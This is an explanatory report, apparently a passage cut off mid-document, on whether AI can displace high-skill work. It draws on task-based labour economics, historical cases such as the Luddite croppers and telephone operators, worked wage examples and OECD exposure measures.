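# Can AI displace high-skill jobs? Automation of analysis and judgement

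## The claim that machines can now do analysis and judgement

Artificial intelligence (AI) could displace high-skill work by taking over tasks that employers have so far hired highly trained people to do, such as lawyers, programmers, financial analysts and doctors. Machines have replaced workers for centuries, but mostly in work that someone could write down as a procedure, such as weaving, sorting and adding up figures. Jobs built on analysis and judgement largely escaped, and for several decades computers raised demand for the people who held them. Economists now ask whether that protection is ending, because current AI systems learn from examples and do not need anyone to write the procedure down.

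In this report, a task is one unit of work, such as reading a scan or drafting a contract clause, and a job is the set of tasks that one person does. Much of the disagreement about AI and employment comes from confusing the two.

### From written rules to learned patterns

The argument starts from what earlier machines could do. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) traces the computer back to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns according to a program on punched cards. One surviving program uses more than 10,000 cards to weave a silk portrait of Jacquard, but a person had to specify every step in advance. Electronic computers also followed steps specified in advance, and as the price of computing power fell more than a trillionfold, they took over much of the work of bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators. Autor and colleagues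 called such tasks routine, meaning that a machine can do them by following explicit rules, not that they are dull or low in status. In 2003, driving through city traffic was not routine in this sense, though most adults manage it without much thought.

Analysis and judgement resisted automation because the people who are good at them cannot fully explain how they do it. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in 1966, "We can know more than we can tell." He argued that schooling in the theory of the motorcar cannot replace a driver's skill. Economists call this tacit knowledge, or know-how that people cannot fully state as rules. An experienced doctor may see that a patient is seriously ill before being able to say which sign gave it away. Programmers cannot code a rule that nobody can state, so the task stays with people.

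Learned systems avoid this obstacle. Engineers collect many examples, such as scans together with specialists' diagnoses, and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until its answers match the specialists'. Nobody has to state the rule, and often nobody can state it even after training. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in a similar way from very large amounts of text, including text that professionals wrote. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026), a set of lecture slides for a graduate course, uses Polanyi's distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge to separate AI from traditional computing.

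The barrier around skilled work has therefore weakened. The 2003 paper allowed for this, describing flexible, creative and problem-solving tasks as ones that "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization". A footnote sets aside neural networks, the ancestors of today's systems, as a technology with little role so far. Speech recognition at the time could handle words and short phrases but only rudimentary conversation. The way people programmed computers had protected lawyers and doctors, and it has since changed.

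The argument removes one reason for thinking that a machine cannot do a given task, but it does not establish that a machine can do every such task. A system that learns from examples needs those examples and some way of telling good answers from bad ones. The argument therefore gives much less reason to expect success where records are sparse or the results of a decision take years to appear.

### Routine and non-routine, manual and cognitive

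Autor and colleagues classified tasks as routine or non-routine and as manual or cognitive, and made a prediction for each combination. The table gives one job as an example of each, but real jobs mix the categories, as when a doctor also keeps records.

| Kind of task | Example | Effect of computers, as predicted in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | Bank teller | Computers replace much of the labour |
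| Routine manual | Assembly-line worker | Computers replace much of the labour |
| Non-routine cognitive | Doctor making a diagnosis | Computers make the worker more productive |
| Non-routine manual | Truck driver | Little effect either way |

A small formula expresses the reasoning behind the predictions for cognitive work. Output is *Q* = (*R* + *C*)^(1−β) × *N*^β, where *R* is the routine work that people do, *C* is the routine work that computers do, *N* is non-routine work, which only people do, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of non-routine work. *R* and *C* are added together because either people or computers can do a routine task. Non-routine work is a separate factor that multiplies the routine part.

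If β is one half, output is the square root of (*R* + *C*) × *N*. With 100 units of each kind of work, one more unit of non-routine work adds about 0.5 to output. If cheap computers raise the routine total to 400, the same extra unit adds about 1. A lawyer who once waited a week for a search of past cases now gets it at once, so each hour of the lawyer's thinking is worth more. Routine workers do badly because their pay per unit of work cannot stay above the cost of a computer that does the same work.

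The formula has no term for a machine that does non-routine work. Suppose such a machine raised the non-routine total to 400 as well. An extra unit of non-routine human work would again add 0.5, and the whole gain from computers would be gone. Employers would also have no reason to pay a person more for such work than the machine costs, as was already true of routine work. In economic terms, the claim about AI is that analysis and judgement move into the bracket.

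The task shifts described by the 2003 framework could account for 60 percent of the estimated shift in US demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. The framework also informed later work on job polarisation, the growth of high-paid and low-paid employment at the expense of middle-paid jobs. The claim about AI is therefore that it reverses a pattern that held for decades.

### The task, the job and the worker

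Public argument often treats three questions as one: whether a machine can do a task, whether the job disappears, and whether the worker loses employment or pay. Answering yes to one question does not settle the next.

The best-known case of confusing a task with a job dates from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, a feature from November 2026, revisits the forecast. AI is now well established in medical imaging, with more than 500 products cleared by US regulators, yet demand for radiologists has risen. Besides spotting abnormalities, radiologists check them against the patient's history, decide how urgent they are, communicate the result and sign the report.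 Hinton was broadly right about the task but wrong about what that meant for the job.

Even where machines can do the work, several things can keep people in their jobs. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) lists customers who want to deal with a person, institutions that require a person to be accountable, and work that requires physical presence. Lower costs can also attract so many new customers that an industry hires more people even though each worker produces more. But a hospital that insists on a human signature today may drop the requirement later, and demand for a cheaper service does not always grow enough to keep everyone busy.

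Changes in the number of jobs in an occupation do not always show how its workers fare. Autor contrasts ride-hailing, where technology removed the expertise and left the labour, with accounting, where it removed supporting tasks and left the expertise. People still work as city drivers, but with a navigation app they no longer need to know the streets, and those who spent years learning them can no longer charge for that knowledge. An occupation can therefore keep all its jobs while its workers lose pay. It can also shrink without leaving anyone worse off, if those who leave find equally good work. An employer may also stop filling junior posts without dismissing anyone, which harms people who would have been hired but does not show up in layoff counts.

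Tests of AI systems on professional work provide evidence about tasks, and counts of positions and vacancies provide evidence about jobs. Only records that follow individual people can show what happened to workers.

### Prediction and judgement

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb treat AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction, which means using available information to fill in what is missing. Judgement means deciding what matters and what to do, and a single task can require both. A doctor predicts when working out which disease a patient has, and uses judgement when choosing a treatment, given what a cure is worth and how much harm a mistake would do. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017), in *Rise of AI will raise importance of good human judgment*, expected cheaper prediction to lead to more decisions, and so perhaps to "a great flourishing of demand for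 human judgment".

Two years later, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb qualified this. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (2019) found that in complicated settings the effect depends a great deal on whether better prediction allows the decision itself to be automated. If it does, judgement may not become more valuable. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), the fullest version of their argument, separates the skill of carrying out a task from two kinds of judgement.

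Payoff judgement is knowing which action to take once the situation is clear. In one example, a doctor diagnoses correctly with probability *p*, and with probability α can name a treatment for the condition diagnosed. Treatment brings a gain if the diagnosis is correct and a loss if it is wrong, and without a treatment nothing happens. Suppose, for illustration, that the gain is 100, the loss is 50, and an AI tool raises *p* from 0.7 to 0.9. The average value of treating a patient then rises from 55 to 85. Because doctors can only treat when they can name a treatment, the tool adds an average of 27 per patient for a doctor with an α of 0.9, three times the 9 it adds for a doctor with an α of 0.3. But the tool also leads doctors to put less effort into the diagnosis, and if effort falls far enough, payoff judgement no longer complements the tool.

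Opportunity judgement is the ability to see what could be improved next, and in the model better tools always make it more valuable. A worker finds an improvement with probability γ, carries it out for a net benefit *M*, and repeats this until no further idea comes. The expected value of the whole process is γ*M*/(1−γ), which equals *M* when γ is 0.5 and 9*M* when γ is 0.9. A tool that raises *M* by a given amount is therefore worth nine times as much to a worker with a γ of 0.9 as to one with a γ of 0.5.

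The result depends on treating α and γ as qualities of the person, but Agrawal and colleagues describe generative AI as supplying aspects of both kinds of judgement. If a tool gave everyone who used it a high γ, employers would have less reason to pay for a person who has one. Agrawal and colleagues also argue that full automation may become less likely as tools improve, because someone has to specify the judgement in advance. This is another form of Polanyi's barrier, and the earlier reply applies. A system can learn from records of what experts decided as well as from records of what was true, though whether it learns to decide well is an empirical question.

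Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that the change has already happened. A model that ranks job applications or drafts a list of possible diagnoses produces what Lovén calls "competent-looking judgment" at a cost close to zero. Lovén expects checked results, legitimacy, a traceable origin, and a community's willingness to accept delegated decisions to become scarce instead. This is an opinion piece without measurements, and the phrase "competent-looking" leaves open whether the judgment is sound. Its more useful observation is that the law still requires a licensed physician to prescribe and a licensed engineer to sign off on a bridge, even when a model did much of the thinking, so the price of the service stays high while the cost of providing it collapses. On that account, professionals are protected by the licence for as long as it is required.

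*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes the opposite side, arguing that human judgements carry values and that people answer for their mistakes with their livelihoods and relationships, whereas a language model estimates which words are likely to come next. This may be right about what judgement is, but it is weaker as a forecast about employment, because a machine can take over a person's task without working the way the person does. Autor and colleagues made that point with the cash machine, which replaced much of a teller's work without being able to verify a signature or make polite conversation. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) points out that human judgement is also noisy, since the same person often answers the same question differently on different days. A language model can be made far more consistent, though its remaining errors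 then tend to run in one direction.

People may lose even the work of checking what AI produces, which is commonly expected to remain theirs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes humans as verifiers of last resort because they can check an AI system's output against their own physical experience of the world. It calls this advantage "strictly provisional", because models that simulate three-dimensional space and physical cause and effect may come to reproduce the intuition that such experience gives. It is also unclear whether people check well. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 review by Ben Green of 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms, which concluded that people are largely unable to do what the policies ask of them. A person whose approval adds little accuracy may still keep the job for as long as law and custom require someone to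 be answerable, but that requirement does not protect judgement in the sense of choosing well.

### Who holds the claim and who doubts it

The strongest statements come from people who build AI. According to Chicago Booth Review, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Elon Musk has said that in a benign future "probably none of us will have a job". Anthropic has also published three scenarios for the US labour market. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) takes its headline from a scenario in which that share is lost in four years. These scenarios describe what could happen under stated assumptions, which is a weaker claim than a forecast.

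People who doubt that AI can displace high-skill jobs mostly accept that it can do the tasks. In their 2026 book *Messy Jobs*, the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that most jobs are bundles of tasks that one person has to perform together. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed employers and workers in 14 countries in 2026. Its report *The employment impact of AI* finds no widespread displacement so far, but a larger risk for early-career and low-skilled workers.

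OECD research has pointed in two directions on which occupations AI affects. *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (2021) found that exposure, roughly the extent to which AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks, falls mainly on high-skill white-collar occupations: business professionals, managers, scientists and engineers, and legal, social and cultural professionals. Cleaners, farm labourers and kitchen assistants were the least exposed. This reversed the pattern of earlier automation, which had mostly affected routine work by lower-skilled people, and it is the most natural finding for supporters of the claim to cite. *Who is Afraid of AI?* (Engberg, Görg and colleagues, 2026) likewise puts data analysts, software developers and translators among the highly exposed.

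*The OECD AI exposure measure*, a 2026 working paper, finds that AI is closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work, and furthest from meeting those of occupations that need contextual judgement and responsibility. Its scale measures the gap between AI and what an occupation requires, with zero meaning that AI already matches the requirements. The gap is 0.8 for office and administrative support and 5.8 for legal occupations, according to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026).

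Much of the conflict comes from what each measure counts. The 2021 scores combine AI's progress in particular abilities, such as deductive reasoning, with how much an occupation uses them. The 2026 index compares AI with everything an occupation requires, including social understanding and accountability. Lawyers rely heavily on reasoning but also answer to clients and courts, so their job can look highly exposed on the first measure and well protected on the second. The 2021 scores also rest on progress between 2010 and 2015, before language models could draft a legal brief. The 2026 index shifts quickly with its inputs. If AI's cognitive capabilities rose by a single level, high exposure would spread from clerical work to computing, business and finance, and parts of management.

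## Historical evidence: which skilled jobs earlier technologies removed

During the first century of industrialisation, machines often replaced skilled workers, and employers hired less skilled people to run them. Later, mostly in the twentieth century, machines took over routine work and raised demand for educated workers, a pattern that AI may be reversing.

### Artisans and factories

The croppers of Yorkshire finished woollen cloth by raising its surface and trimming it with heavy hand shears. They served long apprenticeships and were among the best-paid textile workers. Shearing frames did the same job with cheaper labour, and in 1812 croppers were prominent among the Luddites who smashed the machines. Britain's handloom weavers were a much larger group, and the power loom cut their number from roughly 240,000 around 1820 to fewer than 50,000 by 1850. They are a weaker example of skilled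 workers being displaced, because plain cotton weaving was fairly easy to learn and newcomers had crowded into it, which also pushed pay down.

In gunmaking, machines replaced a skill that nobody could write down. A gunsmith filed and fitted each part of a musket by hand until the parts worked together. Eli Whitney, who won a US government contract for muskets in 1798, wanted machinery to replace "that skill of the artist which is acquired only by long practice and experience". He never fully managed it, but the federal armouries did over the following decades. Engineers changed the product so that any part would fit any gun, and split the work into steps that each needed little training, so the machines did not have to reproduce the gunsmith's skill. Tacit knowledge stopped protecting gunsmiths once guns could be made without it.

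The loss of craft work did not lower skill across the economy. The economic historians Lawrence Katz and Robert Margo found that the share of craftsmen in US manufacturing fell during the second half of the nineteenth century, while the shares of machine operatives and white-collar staff rose. In the economy as a whole, white-collar work grew and farm work shrank. According to Claudia Goldin and Katz, technology began to favour educated workers in the early twentieth century, when factories moved to electric power and continuous production.

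### Computers and the shrinking middle

Computers drove job polarisation by displacing middle-paid jobs the most. According to Autor's 2015 survey of the evidence, sales, clerical, production and machine-operating jobs fell from about 60 percent of US employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012. Employment grew at both ends of the pay scale, among managers, professionals and technicians at the top and carers, cleaners and food workers at the bottom.

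Wage data show more harm from automation than job counts do. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo divided US workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and country of birth, and estimated how much of each group's work automation had taken since 1980. *Skills, Tasks, and Technologies (Part 2)*, a set of lecture slides by Autor (2026), explains their 2022 results. For each industry, they multiplied the share of the group's wages earned there, the group's concentration in routine jobs relative to the industry average, and the percentage fall in labour's share of the industry's income that automation caused. They then added the results across industries. For example, if a group earns half its wages in an industry where automation cut labour's share by 20 percent, and is twice as concentrated in routine jobs as the industry average, its displacement is 0.5 × 2 × 20, or 20 percent, assuming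 its other industries saw no automation.

Displacement was highest in the middle of the wage distribution and among people without a college degree. Between 1980 and 2016, real wages fell by 12 percent in the most displaced fifth of worker groups and rose by about 26 percent in the least exposed groups. Wages had risen by about 50 percent in all the groups from 1950 to 1980, so the later losses did not continue an earlier decline.

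The calculation assumes that only routine tasks can be automated, so it cannot show whether machines have taken over analysis. Legal services is among the industries most affected by automation, along with car making and primary metals. The method attributes that loss to routine jobs in law firms, whether or not lawyers also lost work.

Demand for high-level skills also weakened for a time before language models existed. The economists Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand argued in 2016 that US demand for cognitive tasks rose for two decades and then began to fall around 2000, while the number of graduates kept growing. In their account, graduates took lower-skilled jobs and pushed less educated workers into even lower-skilled ones or out of work. They attributed the fall in demand to firms needing a great deal of skilled work to install computers and reorganise around them, but less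 once the systems were in place. Their explanation implies that demand for skilled work can fall without machine learning systems taking over that work.

The weakness did not show up as a lasting fall in the number of skilled jobs. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), as summarised in a Brookings review of research on AI and employment, found that low-skill and high-skill jobs both grew faster than middle-skill jobs in the 1990s and 2000s. Between 2016 and 2022, high-skill jobs grew faster than both other groups. These findings and those of Beaudry and colleagues can both hold, because Beaudry and colleagues asked whether demand kept pace with the supply of graduates, not how many skilled jobs there were. Skilled workers' trouble seems to have begun around 2000, before chatbots arrived, but the growth from 2016 to 2022 is hard to reconcile with one long decline.

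### What happened to the people

In *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023), Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues followed individual workers in the United States from 1981 to 2016. They identified breakthrough patents, defined as the top tenth on a score that is higher for patents that differ from earlier ones and resemble later ones. They used GPT-4 to sort the tasks in a government dictionary of occupations into routine and non-routine, then measured how closely each patent's text matched each kind of task.

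A patent counted as labour-saving if it was close to an occupation's routine tasks, and as labour-augmenting (helping people do the work) if it was close to the non-routine tasks. The same patent could be both. For example, the patent on a process for copying DNA matched the routine work of laboratory technicians and the non-routine work of biochemists.

Kogan and colleagues then linked these scores to social security earnings records, with about 2.8 million yearly observations of workers aged 25 to 55. They compared people of the same age with similar past earnings whose jobs differed in exposure. The table shows the effect of moving from median exposure to the 90th percentile.

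| Outcome | Labour-saving technology | Labour-augmenting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay in the occupation and industry, over ten years | Down 4.6% | Up 9.1% |
| Earnings of people already in the job, over five years | Down 2.2% to 2.9% | Down 1.0% to 1.7% |
| Earnings of new entrants, compared with similar earlier workers | No clear effect | Up 2.4% to 4.1% |

For scale, average five-year earnings growth fell by 5.2 percentage points in the Great Recession.

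Labour-saving technology caused similar losses among office and factory workers, graduates and non-graduates, and young and old. Within each group, most exposed workers lost little while a few lost a great deal. Exposure raised the chance of losing a job by 1.1 percentage points, from a base of about 17 percent, and Kogan and colleagues attribute about half of the average loss to these extra job losses.

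The right-hand column matters more for skilled work. When a new tool made an occupation more productive, employers hired more people and paid more in total, but existing workers earned less on average. Workers under 35 lost almost nothing, while those in the top 5 percent of pay for their job and industry lost 4.6 percent, and their chance of job loss rose by 3.8 percentage points. Kogan and colleagues think this is because skills are tied to a particular generation of technology, so people with long experience of the old tools lose more when new ones arrive than newcomers who trained on the new ones.

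These findings call for caution because patents record when someone invented a technology, not when employers adopted it. The earnings records also don't show directly when workers entered an occupation, so the sample of newcomers is only about 57,500. To rule out that inventors were targeting jobs already in trouble, Kogan and colleagues also predicted exposure from older breakthroughs in other fields of technology. The estimates were similar in size, and the gap between older and younger workers held up, but the average loss from augmenting technology was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero in the strictest version. The direct losses also exclude a gain shared by everyone in an innovating industry, worth about 2.5 percent of earnings over five years for a typical difference in innovation between industries.

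### Telephone operators

The mechanisation of the telephone exchange was a single change that nearly eliminated an occupation, unlike the thousands of small changes that patents capture at once. Historians know the date mechanisation reached each city. Operators connected calls by plugging wires into a board, and around 1920 this was one of the most common jobs for young American women. AT&T, then the largest US employer, switched more than half of the country's network to dial telephones between 1920 and 1940.

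Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, collected the dates when cities switched to dial from company archives and thousands of newspaper articles. Their main sample is 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched by 1940. The timing was partly haphazard, so comparing cities is roughly like running an experiment. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow women who changed their names on marriage, which earlier methods of linking censuses could not do.

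After a city switched, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent and did not recover. Ten years later, women who already held the job were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than their counterparts in cities that had not switched. Their rate of staying in the job was roughly a third below normal. Women over 25 fared worst, since they were most likely to have made a career of the job, and they were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Women who kept working were in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than those they would otherwise have reached.

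Younger women who came of age after the switch did much better, and their employment rate did not change. Among those working, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8 points. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which Feigenbaum and Gross take as a sign that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. The adjustment was weaker in manufacturing towns and during the Depression.

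The newcomers, women aged 16 to 20, moved into slightly lower-paying occupations, and the wage data are too coarse to rule out a 10 percent change in either direction. The case is also a modest test by today's standards, because the job needed little schooling, it made up about 2 percent of young women's employment, and typing pools and restaurants were growing anyway. A change that reached many professions at once would leave displaced workers fewer other jobs to move into.

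### New kinds of work since 1940

As machines take over old tasks, new tasks for people appear, which keeps economies from running out of work. Economists call this reinstatement, and typing pools and wind-turbine technicians are both examples. It is hard to measure because official statistics track occupations that already exist. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) uses the reference books with which US census clerks classify what people write on their forms. Each edition lists about 30,000 job titles, and clerks propose a new one when an unfamiliar answer keeps turning up. Comparing editions gives a record of new work, including "airplane designer" in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010.

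By this measure, about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in job titles that did not exist in the 1940 index. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production work. These figures are estimates because the census does not count workers by detailed title. Autor and colleagues assume that if a third of the titles in an occupation are new, a third of its workers hold them, and their check against 1940 records suggests that this overstates differences between occupations. Many of the new titles describe older activities that had become common enough to list, such as the work of sommeliers, who existed before their title was added in 2010.

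From 1940 to 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs. After 1980 it shifted towards high-paid professions and, for people without a degree, towards low-paid personal and health services. Polarisation therefore happened both because old middle-paid jobs were lost and because new ones did not appear.

Autor and colleagues also asked which inventions produce new work. They compared the text of patents issued since 1920 with descriptions of the tasks workers perform and of what occupations produce. Patents that resembled workers' tasks counted as automation. For example, a patent for an automatic mail-processing machine would automate the work of mail handlers. Patents that resembled an occupation's output counted as augmentation, such as a method of strengthening fingernails for nail technicians. Augmenting patents predicted where new job titles would appear,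 but automating patents did not. Employment and total pay grew in occupations exposed to augmentation and shrank in those exposed to automation. These results held when they used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict later patents, which makes it more likely that the technology caused the changes.

Inventions that automate work and inventions that augment it tend to arrive in the same occupations, so few jobs meet only one kind. Automation seems to have reduced employment more strongly after 1980 than before, while augmentation's boost to employment grew no stronger, though Autor and colleagues caution that their measures are too rough to settle this. Together with the earnings records, these findings indicate that a technology can augment a profession, creating new work and raising its total pay, while its most experienced members lose ground.

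### How far the precedents reach

The past is a fair guide to how quickly technology displaces workers. According to Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed*, farming employed about 41 percent of American workers in 1900, 16 percent in 1945 and 2 percent in 2000. Over a decline that long, one generation can finish its working life while the next trains for something else. Dial telephones replaced the operators in a city's exchange almost overnight, but took two decades to cover half the network. Brookings reports that the mix of occupations in the United States changed faster between 2019 and 2024 than in several earlier decades, but more slowly than in the 1910s, 1940s or 1950s. The 2019 to 2024 period included the pandemic.

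The Quartz headline is harder to defend as a general rule. Total employment rose after each wave of technology, but population and incomes were also rising, so job counts alone can't show how much of the increase came from the machines. Studies that isolate a technology's effect find that technologies that replace workers reduce employment in the jobs affected, and that employment recovers through jobs elsewhere in the economy, which often go to different people.

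Workers displaced by earlier technologies could move to tasks that no machine of the time could learn, but those displaced by AI may not be able to. Farm families moved to factories and offices, and people who would have become telephone operators went into typing. After 1980, almost all the new work that replaced middle-paying jobs for college graduates was professional. A system that learns from examples may be able to take up a new professional task soon after people invent it, once there are enough examples. If so, the 74 percent of professionals in new kinds of work would also be exposed to automation. The cases from the power loom to the personal computer can't test this, because none of those machines could learn a skill by watching experts use it.

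## Theory: what skill-biased and task-based models predict

Economists use two main models to explain how technology changes pay at different skill levels. In the older, skill-biased model, technology makes people more productive. The newer, task-based model also allows technology to take over their work, so only this model can represent a machine that replaces an expert.

### The skill-biased model

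In the 1970s the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described pay as the outcome of a race between technology, which raises demand for educated workers, and schooling, which raises their number. In the standard version, firms produce everything with two groups of people: skilled workers, usually those with a degree, and unskilled workers. One equation gives the gap in pay between them:

ln(*w*H/*w*L) = ((σ−1)/σ) ln(*A*H/*A*L) − (1/σ) ln(*H*/*L*)

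The left side is the skill premium, the pay of a skilled worker relative to an unskilled one. *H* and *L* are the numbers of skilled and unskilled workers, and *A*H and *A*L are their productivity. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can swap one group for the other. If σ is 2, a 1 percent rise in the relative pay of skilled workers leads firms to cut the ratio of skilled to unskilled staff by 2 percent. The logarithms (ln) turn ratios into approximate percentage changes.

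With σ at 2, both fractions equal one half. If technology raises the relative productivity of skilled workers by 10 percent while universities raise their relative number by 4 percent, the premium rises by about 5 − 2 = 3 percent. More graduates always lower the premium, but technology that makes graduates more productive raises it only if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, firms have so little use for extra graduate work that its price falls faster than its quantity rises.

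Technology enters this equation only through *A*H and *A*L, so the equation can represent AI only as a change in workers' productivity. A search tool that halves the time a lawyer spends on case law raises *A*H. A chatbot that helps people without degrees write as well as graduates raises *A*L and narrows the gap. A system that drafts the contract in place of the lawyer fits neither description, because machines are not among the inputs. Counting the system as extra skilled workers would imply that it competes with lawyers in everything they do, including arguing in court, when in fact it takes over only some of their tasks.

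The model also rules out absolute losses in pay. As long as σ is above 1, any rise in *A*H or *A*L raises the real pay of both groups, though it can raise one group's pay more than the other's. Both gain because more productive lawyers need more work from their clerks, and vice versa.

### Objections from US pay data

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *A task-based approach to inequality*, object to the skill-biased model because few technologies make a worker better at everything. A better paintbrush helps with painting but not with the rest of the job. Their more serious objection is that the model can explain the fall in the real pay of less-educated American men only if technology went backwards. The model also has difficulty explaining the effects of robots. Between 1990 and 2007, employment and real pay both fell in US local areas whose industries were more exposed to industrial robots.

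Another objection is that the skill-biased model needs large productivity gains. In that model, total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, has to rise by 0.83 percent for every 1 percent that technology adds to the skill premium. Automating workers' tasks can raise the premium with much smaller gains. In simulations that Autor reproduces from Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2022 paper, automation between 1980 and 2016 raised the pay of US college graduates relative to people without degrees by 21 percent, about four fifths of the actual increase, while adding only 3.4 percent to productivity. The skill-biased model would need a productivity gain of about 17 percent for the same rise. The simulated gain is small because the displaced tasks made up only about a tenth of the economy and machines cut their cost by about 30 percent, and multiplying the two gives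 roughly 3 percent.

Displacement does not explain everything in these data. The simulations miss much of the pay growth at the very top. Acemoglu and Restrepo think this growth may reflect technologies that made people with postgraduate degrees more productive, as in the skill-biased model. Productivity also grew by 35 percent over the period, so most technical progress took some form other than machines taking over tasks.

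### Tasks, thresholds and pay

Acemoglu and Autor set out the standard task-based model in 2011. In the model, the economy needs a range of tasks, from the simplest to the most complex, to produce its output. Low-, middle- and high-skill workers can each attempt any task, but more skilled workers are better at all of them, and their advantage grows as the tasks get harder.

Employers give each task to the group that does it most cheaply. The cost of a task is a worker's hourly pay divided by how much of the task the worker completes in an hour. If an expert earns 1.67 times as much as a middle-skill worker, employers hire the expert only for tasks that the expert does at least 1.67 times as fast as the middle-skill worker. The task where the two costs are equal is the threshold between the groups, and a second threshold separates middle-skill from low-skill work. Both thresholds move when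 relative pay changes. Employers use machines for any task that machines can do more cheaply than people.

In the simplest version, buyers spend the same amount on every task. If one task becomes cheaper, they buy proportionally more of it and their spending on it does not change. A group that performs 40 percent of the tasks therefore earns 40 percent of all income, and each member's pay is:

pay = output × the group's task share ÷ the group's size

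Suppose an economy has an output of 1,000 and employs four experts, five middle-skill workers and five low-skill workers. Machines already do a tenth of the tasks, and AI then takes over another tenth, all of which experts used to do.

| | Before AI | AI takes a tenth of all tasks | Experts move into middle-skill tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' task share | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Pay of each expert | 100 | 75 | 82.5 |
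| Middle-skill task share | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Pay of each middle-skill worker | 60 | 60 | 54 |
| Low-skill task share | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pay of each low-skill worker | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Machines' task share | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

At fixed output, the experts' pay falls by 25 percent. With a task share of 0.30, their pay would return to 100 only if output rose by a third, to 1,333.

The last column shows what happens when experts respond. Once their pay has dropped to 75, an expert costs only 1.25 times as much as a middle-skill worker, so employers prefer experts for some tasks just below the old threshold. Experts keep moving down until their pay premium again matches their advantage in the last task they take, which in this example happens at a ratio of about 1.53. They recover some of their loss, while middle-skill workers lose 10 percent even though AI took none of their tasks.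 Economists call this a ripple effect. The two groups together still earn 600, so the ripple shifts part of the loss to middle-skill workers without reducing the total. In a fuller calculation, middle-skill workers would in turn compete with low-skill workers for tasks.

### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

The 25 percent fall in the example is the displacement effect. The productivity effect works against it. Machines do the task more cheaply, so output rises, and demand for the remaining human tasks rises with it. For modest savings, the gain in output is roughly the share of tasks taken over multiplied by the saving on each. If AI did the experts' lost tasks 30 percent more cheaply, output would rise by about 3 percent, and each expert would earn about 77, still far below 100. Getting back to 100 would require output to rise by a third, which would need AI that is many times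 cheaper than the experts, or progress from some other source.

Highly productive automation threatens workers less than mediocre automation does. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" for automation that does a job only slightly more cheaply than the people it replaces. Workers lose the task, and the economy gains almost nothing to offset their loss. An AI system that reviews contracts at 95 percent of a lawyer's cost would be an example. The balance can improve later if machines get better at tasks they already perform, because this raises output without displacing more workers.

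Reinstatement, the arrival of new tasks for people, also offsets displacement. In the example, new expert tasks that raised the group's share from 0.30 to 0.35 would raise pay from 75 to 87.5 even if output did not grow. In the United States, displacement and reinstatement roughly balanced for four decades after the Second World War. From 1987 to 2016, according to Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, displacement was 16 percent and reinstatement 10 percent. Total wages per head grew 2.44 percent a year from 1947 to 1987 but only 1.33 percent a year over the next three decades, partly because productivity also grew slowly. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer displacement and reinstatement from changes in the share of each industry's income that goes to workers, after adjusting for the prices of labour and capital. Anything else that cut that share, such as firms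 gaining the power to charge higher prices, could therefore be mistaken for displacement.

Experts can also lose tasks to other people. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term standardisation for technology simplifying a task until workers with less training can do it more cheaply. If AI allowed middle-skill workers to take over 5% of all tasks from experts, expert pay in the example would fall from 100 to 87.5 and middle-skill pay would rise from 60 to 70. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) uses similar models, in which AI tools change what people can do without automating any tasks. In one of them, pay inequality depends on how many workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks. A tool that opens a profession to newcomers can therefore reduce pay in that profession, and an economist who counted only the tasks that machines had taken over would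 miss this effect.

### When machines take over high-skill tasks

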